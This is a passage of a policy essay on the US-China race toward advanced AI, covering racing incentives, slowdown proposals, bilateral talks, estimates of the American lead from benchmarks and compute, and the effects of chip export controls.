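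In a preprint, Roussel and colleagues extend the simple game by letting one country be ahead of the other. When the countries are nearly level and don't fear disaster enough to hold back, both race, because a little corner-cutting could decide who wins. When the leader is far ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other country races in the hope of overtaking it. Pausing becomes more attractive to both if the winner's advantage is smaller, or if neither is sure that superintelligence is possible. In this model, the United States would be close to the most dangerous position if it were only months ahead.

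These are all games between two governments, but American companies also compete with one another. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that "they" in "if we don't build it, they will" could be DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI as well as China. A treaty with China would not by itself stop OpenAI from racing Anthropic.

### Faster development and cautious leaders

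Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks a faster race could be safer. In her chapter of the collection with Fearon, she argues that the dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals have and intend. If AGI came quickly and openly, both countries would know where they stood, and the technology might help them predict each other's actions.

She may be right that uncertainty is dangerous, but her argument depends on openness as much as on speed. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects a fast race to make companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Rendall and colleagues expect it to make them more secretive. If they do become more secretive, a faster race would shorten the uncertain period but increase the uncertainty during it. Governments could also tell each other more about their AI without speeding up.

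Others argue that the leading country can use its lead to be careful, as Aschenbrenner hopes the United States would. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence, and that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about alignment, meaning whether superintelligence would act as its makers intended.

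The companies' record on safety is no more reassuring. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence, then disbanded the team in 2024. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI broke the promise. The paper also gives a better argument for speed. Safety researchers need advanced models to study and may need them as assistants, so slowing all development would slow safety research too. But this is a reason to build better models before the danger arrives, and it doesn't show that researchers would get enough time with each model in a race.

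### Amodei's proposal

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow the development of the most advanced models without giving up the American lead. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, then coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

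The first step, having evaluators inspect models, is the easiest because it causes little delay. Coordinating the pace is harder, since each company gains if it keeps going while the others slow down, and an agreement between competitors might break antitrust law. Whether a long slowdown is feasible depends on global cooperation.

If the United States is six months ahead and American companies work at half speed for six months while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the United States loses three months of progress, or half its lead. A full pause of the same length would remove the whole lead. If the lead were two years, the half-speed period would remove only an eighth of it. A slowdown is therefore easier for a country with a long lead, which the United States probably did not have in 2026.

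The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying American models, because they would have less to copy during a slowdown. It would also be smaller if a chip shortage held them back, which may be why Anthropic wants export controls as well as a slower pace. But if China believed the slowdown was meant to preserve an American lead, it would have little reason to join. A country in the game above holds back because it expects half the prize, whereas Beijing would be agreeing to stay in second place.

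Trump dismissed the idea within two days. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that month that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promising that the United States would keep its lead over China.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and after they met in Washington in September, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The United States called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed on the term, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. Its own statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

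The difference in names could affect what the two sides discuss. Since September the American government has also used "superintelligence" for advanced AI in general, so the title doesn't commit the government to discussing systems that might escape control. A dialogue about all kinds of AI would give China more room to raise chips and trade.

An incident channel deals with the danger that worries Kreps, since one government could use it to tell the other that a cyberattack came from a runaway system, not its army. But it doesn't limit what either country builds. The day after the announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. When he and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, three days after the new American limits on remote access to chips took effect, Trump rejected global regulation of AI.

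Even if both governments wanted an agreement, each would need a way to check that the other was keeping it. Katzke and Futerman think this would be possible because a superintelligence project would be enormous and separate from the ordinary economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the RAND collection, disagree, saying that military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would have to look into each country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe have the stronger case for today's AI, which companies train in the same data centres that serve their customers. Katzke and Futerman could be right about a future government project, but by the time such a project was visible, the other country might already be planning to attack it.

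Vaynman and Volpe have a smaller aim. They propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to make military AI distinguishable, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to become more resilient rather than rely on restraint, so that it could avoid disaster whatever the pace of AI.

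Sharing safety research requires less trust than a pause. Neither government gains if the other loses control of its AI, and neither has to slow down to publish a method that prevents it. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that stop people from using nuclear weapons without authorisation. Washington and Beijing could use their new dialogue to share safety methods while they continue to compete. But some safety research also makes models more useful, so each government would have to decide which results it was willing to give away.

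## How far ahead the United States is

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, and a few put the two countries almost level. Either way, the lead is much shorter than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thinks would bring military dominance, though he thinks a few months might be enough if AI improved fast enough.

### Turning test scores into months

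The most useful scale for measuring the lead is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At about 15 points a year, a model that is 5 points behind is 4 months behind.

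Converting scores into months of lead is imprecise, partly because the scores themselves are imprecise. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models of 2025, a score of 145, with an error range from 140 to 153. That range covers almost a year of progress, which is longer than most estimates of the US lead.

The frontier also moves in jumps. Suppose the best American model scores 150 until June, when a new one scores 158, and in July a Chinese company releases a model that scores 151. The Chinese model is 7 points behind, which converts to 6 months, but the first American model to beat it came out a month earlier. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers, by an average of 8 points. That converts to about 7 months, but Epoch puts the average lag at 4 months. Jumps in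 the frontier may explain the difference.

### Measurements from 2026

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's tests point to a slightly longer lag. In April 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, only on hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that both did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

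In July Moonshot released Kimi K3. Until then American officials had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might have collapsed. In *On Kimi K3*, however, the blogger thezvi judged the model at least four months behind and probably six, and noted that its unofficial Epoch score fell exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. When CAISI and AISI jointly tested how well K3 could exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser, it beat GLM-5.2 but finished far behind the leading American models, The Decoder reported.

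The figures from October and November mostly show a wider gap than the summer's. On the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* therefore puts the lag at six to seven months. The leading American models score 171, though some of these scores come from only a few tests.

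The company Artificial Analysis publishes another index that averages many benchmarks. In late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led it with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article's figure of "up to nine months" is a projection that assumes American measures against copying and chip rental will keep working.

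The estimates that put China closest to the United States are given as percentages. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 describes the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6% in June (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3% in October.

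A percentage gap between test scores doesn't measure a lead in time, and on some scales it means very little. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rates models on office work with Elo scores, a system from chess in which only the difference between two scores matters. Claude Fable 5 scored 1574 and Kimi K3 scored 1543, so K3 was 2% behind. Adding 1,000 to every score would cut the gap to 1.2%, but Fable 5 would still win about 54 of every 100 comparisons. Stanford's figure probably has the same weakness, since its index has compared the two countries on Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers and the votes are turned into a similar score.

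### Why the estimates disagree

All these tests cover models that the public or a government could use, and American companies often hold their best models back for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the American lead, raising Epoch's average from seven months to nine. The two months are a personal estimate that nobody outside the companies can check. Unreleased models matter a great deal if the first to AGI takes most of the gains, because a company can use them in its own research long before anyone else sees them.

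Many of the estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so the two gaps are similar, but the comparison leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max. How far open models trail also depends on the hardware available to run them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that compared models on the Artificial Analysis index. At the start of September, the best open model running on large rented systems was three points behind the closed leader. The best open model that fits on one server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on one graphics processor was 23 behind. Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips, so most organisations that download it could not run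 it themselves.

The measured gap also depends on the test. In the same month, voters ranked Kimi K3 first in the world at building the visible part of websites, ahead of Fable 5, but it got only about 39% right on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. Some American models got close to 90%, as The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports. Developers can also train for the test, and according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. American companies do this as well, so it distorts the measured gap only if Chinese companies do it more or gain more from it. thezvi suspects that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice.

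Tests on realistic work give mixed evidence on the size of the American lead. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, but the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks that suited the closed ones, Mantell and Stewart report. But on the office tasks that Artificial Analysis designed, Kimi K3 met 51% of the marking criteria and Fable 5 met 56%.

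Old tests can also hide a gap. If two models both score 98% on an exam, their scores don't show which one is better. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI, so it is a mistake to measure models from all years with the same set of benchmarks.

A model that does well in a single test may still be too expensive for a customer to use every day. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop. Most of the shops worked perfectly, but according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), they cost $48.99 with Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3, $4.35 with OpenAI's cheaper GPT 5.6 Luna and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. In a Vals test of hacking in November, OpenAI's restricted model completed about 81% of the objectives at $17 to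 $46 a run and a DeepSeek model completed 73% at $2 to $3, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The American lead was larger in the harder of the two scenarios, where the models had to break into one company's network to reach another's. There the American model completed 27 of 31 objectives and the Chinese model completed 21.

Chinese models are not always cheaper to run than American ones. In Artificial Analysis's tests on office tasks, Kimi K3 cost more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

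Some customers buy a cheaper model even though they know it is worse. Ben Cera, who runs the American start-up Polsia, cut his AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of the work to a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. He told Businessweek that he would use Anthropic if cost weren't a problem, El Financiero reports.

### Whether the lead has grown since 2023

The lead shrank between 2023 and early 2025, and measures of it have since diverged. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the gap between open and closed models narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Business Today reports that DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model on Stanford's measure in February 2025, and that models from the two countries have traded the lead several times since.

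Epoch's scores, by contrast, show the American lead growing during 2025. When R1 came out in January, it was about 3 points, or roughly three months, behind OpenAI's o1. In December, Qwen3-Max was nearly 9 points, or seven to eight months, behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Four of the best Chinese models released between July and December scored about 145, while the best American score rose to 154.

| Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap | American lead |
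|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best American against best Chinese model | 3 points (January 2025) | 9 points (December 2025) | Grew |
| Epoch AI, closed against open models | 3 months (before 2026) | 4 months (since January 2026) | Grew slightly |
| AISI, closed against open models on hacking | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) | Shrank |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | 10–15% (average over the previous year) | 6% (June 2026) | Shrank |
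| Artificial Analysis index, closed against open models | 3 points (1 September 2026) | 18 points (late November 2026) | Grew, but the tests changed |

The last row exaggerates the change. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, and its successor scored only 47 in November because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests. Chinese models did slightly worse on the new tests, which include one of how often a model makes things up. But Tom's Hardware also attributes part of the gap to a jump in ability among American models that autumn.

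### What a few months are worth

METR, a research non-profit, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that the best closed models can handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours. If that length doubles every four months, a 4-month lead means the leader's models can do tasks twice as long, and a 12-month lead means tasks eight times as long. Mozilla calculates that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, in which case each month of lead makes a smaller difference to task length.

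| Lead | Points on Epoch's index, at 14 a year | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 4 months | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 7 months | 8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 14 | 8 | 4.5 |

Suppose the best American model can do a 12-hour job, and the length of job models can do doubles every four months. A Chinese model 4 months behind can then do a 6-hour job, and one 12 months behind can do a 90-minute job. A firm with the 6-hour model might split the 12-hour job in two and have someone check each half. With the 90-minute model, it would have to split the job into eight pieces, which takes far more planning and checking, and some jobs can't be split at all.

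Mozilla also found that open models were about 4.4 months behind, but that their task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up within a year. Mozilla campaigns for open models, though, and the results from late 2026 mostly suggest that the gap is not closing.

### Compute, money and researchers

The American advantage is larger in compute than in models. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP estimates that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Since 16 is four doublings, halving the ratio would shorten that lead by only about three months. IFP thinks the measured lead is shorter than 13 months largely because Chinese companies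 copy American models.

Estimates for individual models vary more. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025 with about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, 33 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. OpenAI used only about four times as many for GPT-5 as Alibaba did. Epoch labels all three estimates speculative. If they are roughly right, Alibaba used less compute for Qwen3-Max in 2025 than OpenAI had used for GPT-4 in 2023, but Qwen3-Max scored 145 and GPT-4 scored 126, so better methods made up for a lot of the difference in compute. The largest American training runs grew about 24-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4, so China has not come close to catching up in training compute.

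The United States also has more private investment in AI than China. Stanford's 2026 index counts $285.9 billion of it, and 50 notable American models to China's 30, according to a machine-written summary published by Caixin Global (2026). Private investment is a poor basis for comparing the two countries because it leaves out Chinese state funds and much of what established companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits. China leads in research papers, with 41% of the top ones by Stanford's count.

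Comparing the two countries' researchers is harder, because many of the people China educates work in the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as the American laboratories and have fewer chips for experiments, which makes it harder to attract people back. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. A small team can evidently get within months of a much larger one, at least when it can learn from the larger one's work. The American advantage in people also depends on China, because 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025 were of Chinese origin.

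## Whether export controls and secrecy can preserve a lead

Chinese companies can shorten the American lead by learning how American models work or by getting the chips to build their own. US export controls deal mainly with the chips and have slowed China, but rough estimates suggest that copying shortens the lead more than smuggled and rented chips do.

### How know-how leaks

Published research is the easiest source to use, because a rival only has to read a paper and reproduce the result. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and Chinese companies have built on it as freely as American ones. American companies have since become more secretive about their best results, Kyle Chan of Brookings said in his 2026 testimony to a committee of Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

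A company that publishes a model's weights makes the finished model available to everyone. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese army described building a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Meta's open-weight model Llama.

A company can distil a rival's model without access to its parameters, using only the model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has reported large campaigns of this kind, which it attributes to DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns that spread the questions across networks of accounts to hide who was asking. Sellers can ban suspicious accounts, but a single question from a copier may look just like one from an ordinary customer. Chan thinks there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model, and he cites Chinese companies' published original research as evidence that they do more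 than copy.

Staff who change jobs take what they have learned with them, including which ideas failed, and companies rarely publish their failures. Yonghui Wu, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, left in 2025 to lead model research at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

Theft could close a lead fastest, because a model's parameters are a file that someone can copy. A thief would still need a lot of chips to run the model for many users. Theft can also involve hardware secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the supercomputers Google uses for AI.

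### How chips leak

Nvidia is not allowed to ship its best chips to China, but it can sell them to a distributor in Singapore or Malaysia, which may send them on with false paperwork. Singapore has arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS (2025). Trade statistics also suggest diversion. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

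Nobody knows how many chips reached China despite export controls, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023. The low figure is close to what indictments and press investigations directly support. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

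A Chinese company can also rent chips that a foreign data centre bought legally. It sends its code and data over the internet and gets a trained model back, so no chip has to enter China. About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. DayOne, which runs the two largest, gets 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance.

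### American chip policy from 2022 to mid-2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for chips that both calculated and exchanged data with one another very fast. It intended to refuse most applications from China. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of the H100 that exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

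A year later the bureau stopped testing the connections and judged chips mainly by "total processing performance". This is the number of calculations a chip does each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The H100 does about 989 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, far above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores under 2,400 but has fast memory that makes it useful for running models.

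The 2023 rule also covered chips in other countries if they were "for an entity" based in China. It did not expressly mention renting, so companies concluded that renting was legal, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to limit AI chip exports to most of the world with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have let each country in a large middle group, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, import chips with a total processing performance of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027. That limit equals about 50,000 H100s, and H20s did not count towards it, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, which the government never enforced.

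Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip there, which stopped sales. In July it agreed to allow them again, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, but Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government got 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider H200 applications case by case.

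The bureau still limited what Chinese companies could buy for their data centres abroad. In mid-2026 it issued guidance on chip sales to their foreign subsidiaries, which lawyers saw as a clarification of existing limits (Liu 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that the bureau returned the applications without acting on them.

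China has therefore received a mixture of chips. Nvidia legally sold it weakened ones, first the H800 and then, after the 2023 rule, the H20. Chinese companies also used smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting this supply, and at about 2.8 million based on the work Chinese companies do with AI. The second estimate involves a lot of guessing, so the two may agree partly by luck. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

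### The November 2026 rule on renting

The Commerce Department released a rule on rented chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives "a significant volume of computing power" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it later takes on such customers, and one that already serves them has 90 days to get a licence.

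The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across data centres that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a company needs to train a frontier model.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though buyers based in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the sales. It makes it harder for Chinese designers to order advanced chips from foreign factories such as TSMC's. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule formally ends the Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting the parameters of advanced AI models. American companies must therefore do more themselves to keep their models secret.

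The rule has gaps. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. The same chips can train a language model, so the bureau will have to check what data centres' tenants are doing with them. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.

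The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such services, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited the practice. A foreign data centre that relied on the earlier advice could reasonably object.

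Enforcement of export controls depends on politics. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to protect relations with Beijing, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Companies began to adjust before the rule came out. Oracle cancelled a planned five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, after American officials raised concerns.

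### How many months the controls add

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's AI compute and about a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. These estimates are uncertain, since in April ChinaTalk put the rented share of all compute at more than a third. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that this share would rise from 24% at the end of 2026 to 31% a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

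The institute's figure of 13 months for a 16-fold compute advantage, or about 3.25 months per doubling, can be used to roughly convert these shares into months of lead. Copying recovers about half of the 13 months, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). The table applies both figures to larger cuts in Chinese compute.

| Chinese companies' compute | American compute relative to Chinese | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half |
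|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in 2026 | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| One fifth lower | 20 times | 14 months | 7 months |
| One third lower | 24 times | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| Half as much | 32 times | 16 months | 8 months |
| 1% of the American total | 100 times | 22 months | 11 months |

Ending all chip renting would add a month or two to the lead, or less if copying continued. Ending both renting and smuggling might halve Chinese compute and add about three months. Ending all copying would add six and a half months. The table may understate the effect of the new rule on the best Chinese models, because a company that trains mostly on rented chips would lose much more than a third of its compute.

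ChinaTalk's six-month figure is instead for how much later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of frontier compute. In its model, each additional 10% of rented compute that the rule stops delays them by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require stopping roughly half of the renting. Chinese AI models would be delayed by less, because researchers would keep improving their methods and copying American ones while they waited for chips.

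Anthropic claims that closing the gaps in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Based on the table, 12 months looks possible if distillation stops, but 24 would require American companies to have more than 160 times as much compute. The United States would have to prevent almost all chip smuggling and renting, and Chinese chipmakers would have to make little progress.

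### China's responses

China's most direct response has been to make its own chips. Huawei designs the leading ones, and its main manufacturer is SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's total is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

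SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines, so it uses an older type and prints some layers in several passes, which spoils more chips and raises the cost. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia will use for its newest chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced machine, but Chan says commercial use is probably years away.

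Memory is an even tighter limit in the short run. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data quickly. Huawei relied on South Korean memory for its best chip of 2025, and Chinese companies are only starting to make their own in quantity. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps mean Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers made that year, it would reach only about 11%.

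Huawei makes up for some of this by linking more chips together. One of its systems connects 384, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, though it uses more electricity for the same work. China can supply that electricity, since it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. But Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI.

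The Chinese state pays for much of this effort. In 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls. A separate state-guided venture fund of $138 billion will invest in areas such as robotics.

Chinese companies also try to get more from each chip. Many of their models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each word. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" lets a model compare each word with only the most relevant earlier words. Moonshot stores its parameters as 4-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but take up a quarter of the memory. These methods save compute, but Chinese companies publish many of them, and an American company with 16 times the chips can use them too.

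Beijing can also withhold materials that American industry needs. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and machinery. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven of them, and American carmakers soon ran short of magnets. It announced wider limits in October, then suspended them for a year under a trade truce, which the two governments have extended to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times. After the November rule on renting chips, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The magnet shortage and the H20 decision show that such threats can work.

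### Whether the controls are getting stronger or weaker

Supporters of export controls think the controls will hurt China more as AI needs more compute. A company with few chips can match a rival's training run for a while by training for longer, but not if the runs keep growing several-fold. It also has fewer chips for running experiments and serving customers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

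The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia, even on assumptions generous to Huawei. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Nvidia's chips improve so quickly that the total computing power of Huawei's output still falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%. The forecast depends on Nvidia keeping to its plans and on the United States, the Netherlands and Japan continuing to deny China the best chipmaking machines. It also compares only two companies, so it leaves out the chips that China smuggles, rents or buys from other Chinese designers.

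Critics think the controls push China to become self-sufficient and deprive American companies of a large market. The best evidence is Nvidia's loss of market share. According to Chan, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market before 2023, and Chinese-made chips took nearly 41% in 2025. The research firm Bernstein projects that Nvidia's share will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, according to Park's *The Great Decoupling*. These figures are hard to reconcile, since Nvidia is unlikely to have had only 39% in 2024 if foreign chips still had 59% a year later, but both sets show a steep fall. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Morgan Stanley thinks the Chinese market could be worth $67 billion by 2030.

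Blaming the controls for the whole loss assumes that Chinese companies would otherwise have kept buying from Nvidia. They might have done so for some years. But China announced in 2014 that it wanted to lead the chip industry by 2030, and its regulators discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed them. Chan thinks the controls greatly accelerated China's efforts, but still wants the United States to keep them as one tool among several.

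Huawei can win most of the Chinese market and still produce a small fraction of Nvidia's output, because the controls have limited how much compute China can buy. The H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted in Southeast Asia have about as much processing power as 1.12 million H100s, which is more than Huawei's output for 2026. Selling them might have taken some customers from Huawei, but China would have gained more compute than it lost.

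The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Chan expects the controls to slow China in the near term and perhaps speed up its chip industry later. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, as Hassabis predicts, the controls will have held China back when it mattered most. If it arrives in 2040, China could have had good chips of its own for a decade, and the United States would have lost its leverage and its customers there.

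### Why Chinese companies publish their models

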